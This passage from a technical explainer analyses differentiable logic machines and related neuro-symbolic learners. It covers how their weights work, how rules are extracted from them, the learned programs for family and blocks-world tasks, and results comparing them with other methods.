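With equal weights, the three blocks get the same valuation. Training separates b from the others. Selecting the predicate with the largest weight in each slot then removes the remaining error and makes the module identical to the rule above.

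### Fewer weights than whole rules need

∂ILP and NLRL assign each weight to a complete clause or a pair of clauses, while a DLM assigns weights to the predicates in each slot. With p available predicates and n slots, one module needs p × n weights, whereas weighting every combination of n predicates needs C(p, n). The table compares the two counts for p = 64, the number of inputs to a unit that handles relations between pairs.

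| Conditions in the rule | Weights on predicates | Weights on whole rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 2,016 |
| 3 | 192 | 41,664 |
| 4 | 256 | 635,376 |

A DLM still has more parameters than an NLM of the same shape, because an NLM neuron has one weight per input, while a DLM module has one per input for each slot. The middle NLM layer has 1,760 parameters, and the corresponding DLM layer has 3,520, counting the constants. Networks of neural conjunctions instead give each condition an independent weight, so one rule can have any number of conditions.

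Separate slots can't represent every mixture of rules. Suppose "A and B" and "C and D" are both promising. Weights on whole rules could give each of them 0.5. A module that splits one slot between A and C, and the other between B and D, computes

(0.5A + 0.5C) × (0.5B + 0.5D).

Multiplying the slots' predicate weights gives each of four rules a weight of 0.25, including "A and D" and "C and B", which may be wrong. This problem disappears once each slot puts all its weight on one predicate.

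### Good mixtures without a matching program

Training a DLM on labelled examples lowers the usual loss for classifying atoms as true or false. Zimmer and colleagues warn that a mixture of predicates may give the lowest loss, so a network can solve a task completely without containing a readable solution.

For example, suppose the target is "A or B or C" and the network is a single "or" module with two slots. If A, B and C each have a weight of one third in both slots, the module's output depends only on how many of them are true.

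| True predicates | Output of the mixture | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | False |
| One | 0.556 | True |
| Two | 0.889 | True |
| Three | 1 | True |

If valuations above 0.5 count as true, the mixture is right in every case, while no selection of two predicates is. For example, "A or B" gives a valuation of 0 when only C is true. The loss for a true atom is −log v, which is infinite at v = 0, so gradient descent moves away from "A or B" and back towards a mixture. A two-layer network could represent the target properly as "(A or B) or C", but training could still settle on the mixture first.

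Mixtures cause this problem only when some valuations fall between 0 and 1. The weights in a slot add up to 1, so the slot can output exactly 1 only if every predicate with a non-zero weight is 1, and exactly 0 only if all of them are 0. So if a network's final valuations are all exactly 0 or 1, selecting any predicate with a non-zero weight in each slot leaves the answers unchanged. But a network can score 100% even if some of its final valuations fall between 0 and 1.

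### Noise, temperature and dropout

Zimmer and colleagues use three techniques to push the network towards selecting single predicates. First, they add random noise to the parameters at every training step:

w_P = exp((θ_P + G_P) / τ) / Σ exp((θ_R + G_R) / τ).

Each G is a fresh random number from a Gumbel distribution with scale β. A computer can generate one as −β · log(−log u), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. Combining Gumbel noise with a softmax is called Gumbel-softmax.

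The noise lets a slot try predicates whose parameters are not currently the largest. If two predicates have parameters of 0.3 and 0, noise with β = 1 reverses their order in 43% of draws, so training keeps exploring both. At β = 0.1 this happens in 5% of draws, and at β = 0.005 it practically never happens. Zimmer and colleagues explain that the noise smooths the loss, which helps training avoid settling early on a poor solution. It probably also discourages mixtures, because a slot's output varies more between draws when several parameters are nearly equal than when one is clearly the largest.

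They also lower the temperature during training. In an earlier draft, Zimmer and colleagues give a schedule for labelled tasks in which the temperature falls from 1 to about 0.5 and the noise scale from 1 to about 0.005. At a temperature of 0.5, one predicate gets nearly all the weight only if training also makes its parameter much larger than the others. In a slot with 65 options, a predicate whose parameter is 2 higher than all the others gets a weight of only 0.46, and a lead of 5 raises the weight to 0.997.

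Their third technique is dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step. Zimmer and colleagues say this makes the weights more independent, which helps produce readable solutions. The dropout probability starts at 0.1 and falls to about 0.0005.

### How often training produces a correct program

To test these techniques, Zimmer and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time and trained DLMs on the ten family and graph tasks that Dong and colleagues had used for the NLM. They converted each trained network into discrete rules and counted a seed as successful if its rules classified every test example correctly.

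| Training method | Successful seeds | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax without noise | 58% | 97.3% |
| Noise and dropout held constant | 68% | 97.7% |
| No dropout | 70% | 99.3% |
| Gaussian noise instead of Gumbel | 80% | 99.7% |
| Full method | 95% | 99.8% |

Every change lowered the success rate, and removing the noise lowered it the most. The average accuracies are all high, but the many unrelated pairs of people inflate them, as they did for the memory network, so the share of successful seeds is more informative.

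The comparison is slightly uneven because the full method probably had twice as many runs as the alternatives. Zimmer and colleagues describe five runs per task, or 50 in all, but 95% of 50 is not a whole number. The figure does match their main experiment, in which 95 of 100 runs succeeded. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the difference between 58% and 95% is too large to be due to chance.

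In the main experiment, NLMs succeeded in 86 of 100 runs on the same tasks. Most of the DLM's advantage came from two tasks. On maternal great uncles, it succeeded in seven of ten runs and the NLM in two, and on paths of at most six edges, it succeeded in nine and the NLM in six. However, the DLM for maternal great uncles had nine layers and Dong and colleagues' NLM had four, so the extra depth may explain some of the improvement.

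### Extracting the program

Once training is over, a computer turns the network into a program in three steps.

1. It keeps the predicate with the largest weight in each slot. Mathematicians call this operation argmax.
2. It replaces the soft operators with ordinary "and", "or" and "not".
3. It starts from the output and collects the modules that the output uses, then the modules that those use, and so on back to the input facts. It discards everything else.

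The last step removes most of the network. A DLM with five layers, breadth 3 and eight predicates per unit has up to 160 modules. Each module has two slots, so the output can depend on at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 modules, and a learned program often uses fewer.

The extracted program also takes less computation to run than the full network. The full network computes every predicate of every arity, which takes as much computation as an NLM of the same shape multiplied by the number of slots per module. The extracted program takes time of order m^B · p, where m is the number of objects, B is the breadth and p is now the number of predicates in the program. If the program uses no relations among three objects, the computer can skip all the triples, even if the network had breadth 3. The program also needs less memory because it stores truth values instead of decimal numbers.

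Unlike the rules that ∂ILP prints, an extracted DLM program replaces the network, so a reader sees exactly the rules that the computer runs. However, argmax always selects the option with the highest weight, even if that weight is 0.4 and the next highest is 0.39. The program can then behave differently from the network it came from, so it has to be tested separately.

### The grandparent program

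One of the labelled tasks is to derive IsGrandParent(a, b), meaning that b is a grandparent of a. The input predicates follow the same order: IsSon(a, b) means that b is a son of a. Zimmer and colleagues trained a DLM with five layers and breadth 3, and they print the extracted program with descriptive names that they added themselves:

- IsChild1(a, b) ← IsSon(a, b) ∨ IsDaughter(a, b)
- IsChild2(a, b) ← IsSon(a, b) ∨ IsDaughter(a, b)
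- IsGCP(a, b, c) ← IsChild2(a, c) ∧ IsChild2(c, b)
- IsGPC1(a, b, c) ← IsChild1(c, a) ∧ IsChild(b, c)
- IsGPC2(a, b, c) ← IsGPC1(a, b, c) ∨ IsGCP(b, a, c)
- IsGP(a, b) ← ∃c IsGPC2(a, b, c) ∧ ∃c IsGPC2(a, b, c)
- IsGrandParent(a, b) ← IsGP(a, b) ∧ IsGP(a, b)

The fourth line refers to IsChild without a number, but IsChild1 and IsChild2 are identical, so this makes no difference. The last two lines repeat a condition, and "P and P" is the same as P. The fifth line takes more thought. Swapping the first two arguments of IsGCP gives IsChild2(b, c) ∧ IsChild2(c, a), which has the same meaning as IsGPC1(a, b, c). The "or" therefore joins two copies of one condition, and three lines remain:

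- IsChild(a, b) ← IsSon(a, b) ∨ IsDaughter(a, b)
- IsGPC1(a, b, c) ← IsChild(c, a) ∧ IsChild(b, c)
- IsGrandParent(a, b) ← ∃c IsGPC1(a, b, c)

In words, b is a grandparent of a if b has a child c and c has a child a. This rule is correct for families of any size and doesn't use the input predicates for fathers and mothers.

Zimmer and colleagues attribute the repetition to the network's size. They chose a large network because a designer usually doesn't know in advance how many layers a solution needs. The correct definition needs only three or four layers, so the rest have to pass the answer along. A module could do this with the constant True, but "P and P" works equally well once P is true or false, so training doesn't select for the version a person would find clearer.

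### The move rule for On

In the On task, an agent has to put one particular block on another. The extracted program has five lines:

- Pred1(x, y) ← GoalOn(y, x) ∨ IsFloor(x)
- Pred2(x, y) ← ¬On(x, y) ∧ Top(x)
- Pred3(x, y) ← Pred1(y, x) ∧ Pred2(x, y)
- Pred4(x, y) ← Pred1(y, x) ∧ Pred1(y, x)
- Move(x, y) ← Pred3(x, y) ∧ Pred4(x, y)

Pred4 repeats a condition that Pred3 already includes. Removing it and substituting the definitions of Pred1 and Pred2 gives a single rule:

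Move(x, y) ← (GoalOn(x, y) ∨ IsFloor(y)) ∧ ¬On(x, y) ∧ Top(x)

The agent moves a clear block to its goal or to the floor, unless the block is already there. The condition ¬On(x, y) prevents useless moves, such as putting c on the floor when it is already there. Jiang and Luo's agent couldn't learn this condition because its language has no negation.

The rule often allows several moves. A softmax with a temperature of 0.01 then chooses among them, in practice giving each the same probability. Zimmer and colleagues deliberately keep this step separate from the program, because a program that always allowed exactly one move would need extra rules to rank equally good moves, which would make it harder to read.

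Like Jiang and Luo's policy for this task, the rule is flawed because it doesn't require the goal block to be clear. Suppose a is on c, c is on b, and the goal is to put a on b. The rule allows two moves, a to the floor and a onto b, but the second is impossible because c is on b. The agent chooses the impossible move half the time and nothing happens, so it needs two attempts on average to put a on the floor, and another two to move c off b for the same reason. It needs five attempts on average to reach the goal, when three moves would be enough.

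A reader can repair the rule by adding one condition:

Move(x, y) ← ((GoalOn(x, y) ∧ Top(y)) ∨ IsFloor(y)) ∧ ¬On(x, y) ∧ Top(x)

The repaired agent solves the example in three moves.

### A rule for fathers that looks for mothers

HasFather(a), meaning that a has a father in the family tree, should be the easiest of the family tasks, because the input includes IsFather and one reduction gives the answer. Zimmer and colleagues print a nine-line program for it without simplifying or interpreting it. In the table, which follows the program line by line, F stands for ∃b IsFather(a, b), "a has a father", and M stands for ∃b IsMother(a, b), "a has a mother".

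| Predicate | Definition in the program | Simplified |
|---|---|---|
| Pred1 | F ∧ M | F ∧ M |
| Pred2 | F ∨ M | F ∨ M |
| Pred3 | M ∨ M | M |
| Pred4 | Pred1 ∨ Pred2 | F ∨ M |
| Pred5 | Pred3 ∨ Pred3 | M |
| Pred6 | Pred4 ∧ Pred5 | M |
| Pred7 | Pred6 ∨ Pred6 | M |
| Pred8 | Pred6 ∨ Pred6 | M |
| HasFather | Pred7 ∧ Pred8 | M |

Pred4 becomes "F or M" because anyone with both parents also has at least one. Pred6 is "(F or M) and M", which equals M because "F or M" is true whenever M is. The remaining lines repeat M, so the program for "has a father" actually tests whether a person has a mother.

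This program would still get a perfect score if everyone in the data had either both parents or neither, which appears to be the case. Zimmer and colleagues used the data generator of Dong and colleagues, who say that it adds people one at a time, marries couples, and samples each new person's parents, who "could be none" if they are not part of the tree. This description suggests that the generator assigns each person both parents or neither. If so, F and M are equal for every person in every training and test family, which would explain how all ten DLM runs on this task could score 100% even if some had learned the wrong rule.

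The loss is also the same for both rules, so training doesn't favor fathers over mothers. More random tests wouldn't reveal the difference, because the same generator would produce them. The program would fail on a real family record that lists only one parent, and someone who simplified the rules could predict this failure without new data. An NLM trained on these families could have learned the same shortcut, but its weights would be much harder to check.

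Simplifying the program takes some work even in this easy case. If we write it as one unsimplified formula, the formula has 32 conditions, because each of the five layers doubles the number. The nine-layer program for maternal great uncles could require 512. HasFather is easy to check because it depends on only two facts, F and M, and so has four cases. Programs about relations among several people have more cases.

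### Printed programs that can't be correct

The program for IsUncle(a, b), meaning that b is an uncle of a, has 14 lines. One of them contradicts itself:

Pred5(a, b, c) ← ¬IsMother(a, b) ∧ IsMother(a, b)

Nobody can both be and not be a's mother, so Pred5 is always false. The error spreads through these lines:

- Pred8(a, b) ← ∃c Pred5(a, b, c) ∨ ∃c Pred5(a, b, c)
- Pred11(a, b) ← Pred8(a, b) ∧ Pred7(b, a)
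- Pred13(a, b) ← ¬Pred11(a, b) ∧ ∀c Pred12(a, b, c)
- IsUncle(a, b) ← Pred13(a, b) ∧ Pred13(a, b)

Pred8 and Pred11 are also always false, so ¬Pred11 is always true and has no effect. Only Pred12 is left to decide who is an uncle:

- Pred12(a, b, c) ← ¬Pred9(a, b) ∨ Pred10(b, c, a)
- Pred10(a, b, c) ← ¬Pred2(b, a) ∨ Pred3(a, b)

Pred2(b, a) means that b is a child of a, and Pred3(a, b) is true whenever a is not a son of b. Pred10 can therefore be false only if b is a child of a and a is a son of b. This is impossible, so Pred10 is always true, as are Pred12 and Pred13, and the program, taken literally, labels every person an uncle of every other person.

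The program that Zimmer and colleagues tested can't have done this, because it classified every pair correctly. The mistake is probably in the printed version. They left expansions and reductions out of the grandparent program to make it easier to read, and several lines of the uncle program have inconsistent arguments. The program defines Pred4 and Pred6 with two arguments but uses them with three, and defines Pred7 with one but uses it with two. Pred5 has three arguments, but its definition doesn't mention c. If its second condition were IsMother(a, c), the line would mean that c is a's mother and b is not, which is possible.

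The program for HasSister has a similar problem. If we ignore the extra arguments, Pred4 requires one person to be both the father and the mother of another, so nobody would have a sister. The HasFather program is more reliable evidence because its invented predicates all have one argument and it uses them consistently.

Another doubtful case is the program for Stack, the task of gathering blocks into one column. Zimmer and colleagues write that a DLM found it, but it matches Jiang and Luo's Stack policy clause for clause. It includes the same unnecessary second argument, which Jiang and Luo blame on a pruning rule that DLMs don't have. Computing the printed clauses would take five layers, but the DLM for this task had four. The program also shares that policy's random start when every block is on the floor, yet the reported return didn't vary. The tested agent therefore probably used a different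 program, and checking its behavior would require the extracted file rather than the printed version.

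## Differentiable Logic Machines as agents

Zimmer and colleagues tested DLMs on six tasks in which an agent learns from reward. On four of them, training with reward produced a policy that could be extracted automatically as a logic program and that scored as well as an NLM. On the two hardest tasks, Path and Blocksworld, training with reward produced good policies only in networks that kept mixing predicates. Good logic programs for these two tasks came from training DLMs to imitate a teacher.

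### Labelled tasks

On each of the ten family and graph tasks, the best DLM and the best NLM both scored 100% on small and large scenes, but DLM training succeeded more often. The gap was widest for maternal great uncles, where training succeeded on 70% of seeds for DLM and 20% for NLM.

The two percentages come from different tests. The NLM's success rates match those that Dong and colleagues reported on all ten tasks, so Zimmer and colleagues probably took them from that paper. Dong and colleagues counted a run as successful if its training loss fell below a threshold, whereas a DLM's extracted rules had to classify every test case correctly. An NLM that narrowly missed the threshold might still have passed the DLM's test, so the real gap may be smaller.

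The comparison also included dNL-ILP, Payani and Fekri's network of neural conjunctions. It succeeded in 32% of runs overall but never succeeded on six of the ten tasks. Payani and Fekri hadn't tested it on these tasks, so Zimmer and colleagues had to find suitable settings themselves.

### Six tasks, four kinds of training

Stack, Unstack and On are Jiang and Luo's tasks with four blocks. Sorting, Path and Blocksworld, in which the agent rebuilds a target arrangement of numbered blocks, come from Dong and colleagues. Zimmer and colleagues trained DLMs in four ways:

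- A *soft DLM* learns from reward and may go on mixing predicates, so it has no program to read.
- A *readable DLM* learns from reward while the noise and temperature fall, until each slot selects one predicate.
- An *incremental DLM* is a stack of readable DLMs that learn from reward one after another.
- An *imitating DLM* is a similar stack that learns to copy a teacher's moves.

The table shows the average reward of the best seed. For the first three tasks, each figure is an average over five variations of the training scene.

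| Task | NLRL | NLM | Soft | Readable | Incremental | Imitating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstack | 0.914 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| Stack | 0.877 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.920 |
| On | 0.885 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 |
| Sorting, 10 numbers | 0.866 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Sorting, 50 numbers | no memory | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0.559 |
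| Path, 10 points | no memory | 0.970 | 0.970 | none | 0.319 | 0.970 |
| Path, 50 points | no memory | 0.970 | 0.970 | none | 0.004 | 0.970 |
| Blocksworld, 10 blocks | no memory | 0.888 | 0.904 | none | none | 0.894 |
| Blocksworld, 50 blocks | no memory | 0.153 | 0.159 | none | none | 0.230 |

"No memory" means the system ran out of memory, and "none" means extraction gave no working program. Only the imitating version of the DLM solves Path with a readable policy, although the abstract lists Path among the problems that a DLM can solve this way.

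### Perfect scores on the small tasks

Zimmer and colleagues print the policy that a DLM learned for Unstack:

- Pred2(x) ← ∃y ∃z (On(x, y) ∧ On(y, z))
- Pred(x) ← Pred2(x) ∧ Top(x)
- Move(x, y) ← IsFloor(y) ∧ Pred(x)

If x is on y and y is on something, then y must be a block, because the floor rests on nothing. The agent therefore takes any clear block that is on another block and puts it on the floor. Every move the policy permits is useful, so the agent takes the fewest possible moves in any scene.

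The score on On is also optimal. Block a starts at the bottom of a column and must end up on block b. Two rearranged columns of four blocks need four moves each, and columns of five, six and seven blocks need five, six and seven moves. With a penalty of 0.02 per move, the average return is 0.896, which is the reported score.

The rule for On lets the agent try to put a on b while b is covered, but this flaw can't show up in these scenes. Because b is above a, the agent has to move b and everything else above a to the floor before a is free, and by then b is clear too.

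### Sorting and the cost of a move

The description of the training algorithm for agents includes only a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, but scores such as 0.939 imply that moves are also penalized. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.01 per move. If the same penalty applied here, a score of 0.939 would mean an average of 6.1 swaps to sort ten numbers, which is below the theoretical minimum average of 7.1.

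The scores are consistent with a reward of 1 for the last move and −0.01 for every earlier move. An agent with average reward R would then take 1 + (1 − R)/0.01 moves on average. This gives 7.1 swaps for sorting 10 numbers and 45.1 for 50, both close to the theoretical minimum. It also gives four moves for Path, the length of the shortest path in Dong and colleagues' tests.

The readable Sorting agent was therefore about as efficient as possible. Zimmer and colleagues say that a rule that swaps any two numbers in the wrong order is good enough for short lists, but that a general solution for every length needs recursion. A stricter rule does the job without recursion. Let Inverted(x, y) mean that position x comes before position y and holds the larger number:

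Swap(x, y) ← Inverted(x, y) ∧ ¬∃w (Before(w, x) ∧ Larger(w, y)) ∧ ¬∃z (Before(x, z) ∧ Larger(y, z))

The second condition requires that no number before x is larger than the one at y, and the third that no number after x is smaller than the one at y. Position x is therefore where y's number belongs, so each swap puts a number in its final place. For the list 3, 2, 1, the rule permits only the swap of 3 and 1, which sorts the list. The looser rule permits three swaps, two of which result in three moves overall. The stricter rule fits into three layers of breadth 3, and the DLM for Sorting had four layers. Zimmer and colleagues don't print the program it learned, but its score is what a rule of this kind would produce.

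### The recurrent critic

NLRL and the NLM agents learned with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that estimates an action's value from the rewards that happened to follow it. Zimmer and colleagues added a critic to make these estimates less noisy.

A critic for relational agents has to turn tables of any size into one number. An NLM could do this by taking the minimum over all objects, but Zimmer and colleagues consider this too crude. The minimum of "x is in place" shows whether every block is in place, but not how many are out of place, and the expected reward depends on how many moves remain.

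They used gated recurrent units (GRUs) instead. A GRU reads a list one item at a time and keeps a summary h, a short list of numbers, which it updates after each item:

hₜ = zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − zₜ) ⊙ cₜ

Here cₜ is a proposed new summary that the unit computes from the current item and the old summary. The gate zₜ contains numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old summary to keep, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. For a blocks world, the critic works in three steps.

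1. For each object x, one GRU reads the row of relations from x to the other objects, and another reads the column of relations from the other objects to x. Together they summarise what x is on and what is on x.
2. A further GRU reads the objects one after another, taking in each object's summaries and properties.
3. A multilayer perceptron turns the final summary into a prediction of future reward.

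The number of weights doesn't depend on the number of objects. A GRU's output, unlike a maximum or minimum, can depend on the order in which it reads the objects. This doesn't affect the trained policy, and the critic doesn't make the policy harder to read, because the agent needs the critic only during training.

With the critic in place, Zimmer and colleagues could train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. PPO maximises the average of

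min(ωA, clip(ω, 0.8, 1.2) · A),

where A is the advantage of an action, ω is its new probability divided by its old one, and clip keeps ω between 0.8 and 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.5, the objective stops rewarding any increase beyond 0.6 until the agent has collected new experience.

Both DLMs and NLMs learned much faster with the critic, on average across Stack, Unstack and On with five seeds. The experiment compared REINFORCE with the whole new training scheme, which includes PPO, so PPO may explain part of the improvement. The learning curves cover about 200 episodes for the NLM and 3,000 for the DLM, which suggests that the DLM needs far more training. Zimmer and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment on the harder tasks, where rewards are rarest.

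### Curriculum against rules

Like Dong and colleagues' agents, the DLMs learned Sorting, Path and Blocksworld through a curriculum. The lessons went from 3 to 15 numbers in Sorting, from 3 to 10 points in Path, and from 2 to 12 blocks in Blocksworld. Every ten epochs, the agent took an exam of 100 problems and moved on to the next lesson if it solved them all.

Zimmer and colleagues found that this way of training conflicts with learning discrete rules, for example when an agent settles on them during an early lesson.

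1. It finds a rule that works in small scenes. In Path with three points, for example, it could go to the target if the target is a neighbour, and otherwise to any neighbour. This never fails, because an agent that isn't next to the target has only one neighbour to choose.
2. The falling temperature gives nearly all the weight to the predicates in this rule.
3. The next lessons need a different rule, because some neighbours now lead away from the target.
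4. The weights hardly respond to the new lessons. The slope of a softmax weight w with respect to its own parameter is w(1 − w)/τ, where τ is the temperature. This is 0.19 for a weight of 0.25 at a temperature of 1, but only 0.002 for a weight of 0.999 at a temperature of 0.5.

The alternative is to let the network mix predicates until the last lesson. Zimmer and colleagues did this in these three tasks by lowering the temperature and noise only in that lesson. Mixing predicates let the agent pass every lesson, but the final mixture was hard to turn into rules. They attribute this to the many local optima, which are settings of the weights that no small change improves. Sorting probably didn't have this problem because a good rule for short lists also works for long ones.

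The softmax that chooses among the actions may add to the difficulty. At its temperature of 0.01, an action with a valuation of 0.90 is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as one with 0.85. A soft DLM can therefore rank actions by tiny differences in valuation, much like the "tricky policies" that Jiang and Luo tried to prevent. If extraction makes both actions true, the agent loses this ranking and picks one of them at random.

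Because this softmax is outside the logic program, someone reading the rules can predict which moves an agent might make, but not always which one it will choose. If the program permits no action, every action in the task becomes equally likely.

### Stacking several networks

Incremental training builds a long program in parts:

1. Train a new DLM from random weights until it selects single predicates, and extract its program.
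2. Stop if the program solves the task.
3. Otherwise, add the invented predicates in the program to the input facts, and return to step 1.

Even a program that fails may contain a useful concept, such as "x is in its final position", which the next DLM can use as if a person had supplied it. Each new DLM also starts with uncommitted weights, so a choice made by an earlier network can't block it.

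Stacking was not enough with reward alone. On Path, the incremental DLM scored 0.319 with 10 points and 0.004 with 50. If the agent had as few moves as in Dong and colleagues' version, a failed attempt would lose about 0.04 in reward, and these scores would correspond to reaching the target in roughly 36% and 4% of attempts. On Blocksworld, training produced no working program. Stacking still needs some early success, because an agent that never reaches the goal gets no information about which predicates are useful.

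A hand-written policy for Path is also easy to get wrong. Zimmer and colleagues offer a recursive policy that lets the agent move to any neighbour connected to the target by a chain of edges. Because the graph is undirected, the agent can always turn back, so every neighbour meets this condition whenever the target is reachable. The agent would therefore walk at random. A correct rule has to compare distances and pick a neighbour closer to the target.

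Imitation gives the network a correct answer in every state, so training doesn't depend on a rare reward. For Blocksworld, a teacher produced solutions to problems with seven blocks, and the DLMs learned to predict its moves. Zimmer and colleagues say that a soft DLM could serve as the teacher, but they don't specify which policy they used. They added a DLM to the stack only if its program improved on the previous one, and otherwise restarted it from new random weights.

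This produced working programs for both tasks. The Blocksworld program took four stacked DLMs of eight layers each. With breadth 2 and eight predicates per unit, this stack contains up to 768 modules, although the program may use far fewer. A hand-written policy for the same task has 23 rules. Zimmer and colleagues don't print the learned program, so their result shows that a logic program can do the task, but not that a person could follow it.

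### Blocksworld rewards as moves

The Blocksworld rewards are easier to compare when converted to numbers of moves. The conversion assumes that the agent solved every problem. The table also includes the earlier estimate for the simple plan of unstacking everything first.

| Policy | Moves, 10 blocks | Moves, 50 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| NLM | 12.2 | 85.7 |
| Soft DLM | 10.6 | 85.1 |
| Imitating DLM | 11.6 | 78.0 |
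| Simple plan (estimate) | 12 | 81 |

If the last move also incurred the 0.01 penalty, all the agents' figures would be one move lower. The NLM's figures are close to the 12 and 84 that Dong and colleagues measured, which supports the conversion.

According to the abstract, DLMs outperform other unreadable agents by up to 3.9%. This figure appears to be the ratio of the rewards with 50 blocks, which were 0.159 for the soft DLM and 0.153 for the NLM. In moves, the difference is 0.6 out of about 86, or 0.7%. The soft DLM's reward also had a spread of 0.11, equivalent to 11 moves, so a difference this small could easily be chance and is weak evidence that the soft DLM generalises better.

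The imitating DLM's advantage is larger, at seven or eight moves. Zimmer and colleagues take this as a sign that discrete rules help an agent generalise, which is plausible because small errors in soft valuations can build up in larger scenes. But the imitating DLM also had a teacher and up to four times as many layers, and it learned without a curriculum. If the teacher was better than the soft DLM, the student may have just copied a better method. Training a soft stack on the same teacher's moves would separate these explanations.

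### What the best seed hides

All the agents' scores come from the best seed. Zimmer and colleagues also report how many seeds succeeded for the labelled tasks, but not for the agents, so the table doesn't show how many runs produced a readable Sorting policy.

The spreads don't fill this gap. A spread of 0 on Unstack describes how one agent's results vary across tests, not how training runs differ. The critic's learning curves average over several seeds, but only on the three easy tasks. Dong and colleagues did report success rates for their agents, and many runs failed on Path and the blocks world.

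It therefore remains unknown how reliably reward produces readable rules on Stack, Unstack, On and Sorting.

### Memory and time

Zimmer and colleagues measured how much time and memory an extracted program saves on two supervised tasks, finding grandparents and finding nodes with exactly two outgoing edges.

| Test | NLM time | Program time | NLM memory | Program memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandparent, 50 people | 7 s | 3 s | 820 MB | 124 MB |
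| Grandparent, 100 people | 17 s | 10 s | 6,093 MB | 1,002 MB |
| Grandparent, 130 people | – | 19 s | – | 2,161 MB |
| Two edges, 10 points | 6 s | 2 s | 844 MB | 40 MB |
| Two edges, 15 points | 9 s | 3 s | 4,342 MB | 254 MB |
| Two edges, 35 points | – | 33 s | – | 6,666 MB |

A dash means the NLM ran out of memory. The NLM could handle at most 120 people in the first task and 15 points in the second. With 100 people, dNL-ILP used 1,994 MB of memory, less than the NLM, but took 464 seconds.

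The program's memory use still rises steeply with the number of objects. Going from 50 to 100 people multiplies it by eight, as expected for a rule that relates three people. The two-edges task relates four points, and going from 10 to 20 points multiplies memory use by 18.

Training a DLM takes more time and memory than training an NLM. On the grandparents task, the DLM took 1,629 seconds and 382 MB, compared with 1,357 seconds and 70 MB for the NLM. On the two-edges task, it took 3,238 seconds and 1,372 MB, compared with 2,522 seconds and 844 MB. The user only has to train the DLM once, and the resulting program needs fewer computing resources for every later decision.

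Zimmer and colleagues say that the Sorting program also needs less time and memory than the NLM, but they give no measurements for any agent. The Blocksworld program could be slower because it has many layers, but its memory use should be modest because it relates at most two objects at a time.

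## Learning which conditions belong in a rule

A slot in a DLM selects one predicate, so a person has to decide in advance how many conditions a rule can have. The alternative is to give every possible condition its own weight and learn during training which ones belong in the rule. *Learning Algorithms via Neural Logic Networks* (Payani and Fekri, 2019) described neurons for "and" and "or" that work this way. Payani and Fekri then built a forward-chaining learner, dNL-ILP, from such neurons in *Inductive Logic Programming via Differentiable Deep Neural Logic Networks* (2019).

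### Membership weights

Each condition has a membership weight m between 0 and 1. A weight of 1 puts the condition in the rule and a weight of 0 leaves it out. The network computes m = σ(cw), where w is a trainable number and c is a constant of at least 1. For conditions with valuations x₁ to xₙ, the neurons compute

- neural conjunction: (1 − m₁(1 − x₁)) × … × (1 − mₙ(1 − xₙ))
- neural disjunction: 1 − (1 − m₁x₁) × … × (1 − mₙxₙ)

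In a conjunction, a condition with a weight of 0 contributes a factor of 1, so it has no effect, while a condition with a weight of 1 contributes its own valuation.

Suppose a conjunction learns Moveable from the conditions Clear, Block (meaning "not the floor") and OnFloor. Partway through training, their weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. In the usual scene, a is on b, and b and c are on the floor.

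| x | Clear | Block | OnFloor | Factors | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 × 1 × 0.9 | 0.9 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 | 0.1 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| floor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.018 |

Block a is moveable, so its output should be 1, and gradient descent lowers the weight of OnFloor. Block b is not moveable, so its output should be 0, and gradient descent raises the weight of Clear. Only the floor provides evidence about the weight of Block, and this evidence disappears once Clear has a weight of 1, because the floor's output is then 0 regardless of Block's weight.

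After training, Payani and Fekri switch off every condition whose removal leaves the loss unchanged. In this example, that would remove the Block condition and leave the rule "x is moveable if x is clear", which works because the floor is never clear.

A layer of conjunctions followed by a disjunction gives a formula in disjunctive normal form, an "or" of several "ands". Every Boolean formula has an equivalent in this form, although some need a huge number of conjunctions. Adding 1 − x as an input for each x allows negated conditions and only doubles the number of weights. When a rule has extra variables, the network evaluates the rule for every choice of objects for them and joins the results with "or".

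From examples with the numbers 0 to 6, dNL-ILP learned this program, in which Mul(a, b, c) means a × b = c:

- Mul(a, b, c) ← Zero(b) ∧ Zero(c)
- Mul(a, b, c) ← Mul(a, d, e) ∧ Inc(d, b) ∧ Add(e, a, c)

The second clause adds a to a × d to get a × (d + 1). ∂ILP can't represent this program because it allows only two conditions per clause and two arguments per predicate. Payani and Fekri supplied Zero, Inc and Add and chose the number of variables, conjunctions and rounds, but they wrote no rule templates.

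### More possible rules, harder training

In Payani and Fekri's "less than" example, a rule with three variables has 18 possible conditions. Two softmax slots would need 36 weights and could represent 171 rules. With one membership weight per condition, 18 weights can represent any subset of the conditions, or 262,144 rules.

This freedom makes training harder. Raising one membership weight doesn't lower the others, as it would with softmax, so unnecessary conditions can stay in the rule. Long products also shrink more here, because a conjunction starts with every possible condition. If 20 conditions are false and each has a weight of 0.5, the output is about one in a million, which gives an agent almost no learning signal. *Deep Inductive Logic Programming meets Reinforcement Learning* (Bueff and Belle, 2023) avoids this by starting all the membership weights near 0. With weights of 0.05,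 the same conjunction outputs 0.36. These difficulties may partly explain why dNL-ILP succeeded in only 32% of runs in Zimmer and colleagues' comparison.

Weights can also stop between 0 and 1, especially if no exact rule fits the data. When Payani and Fekri want readable rules, they add a penalty proportional to m(1 − m), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1.

### Learning relations from images

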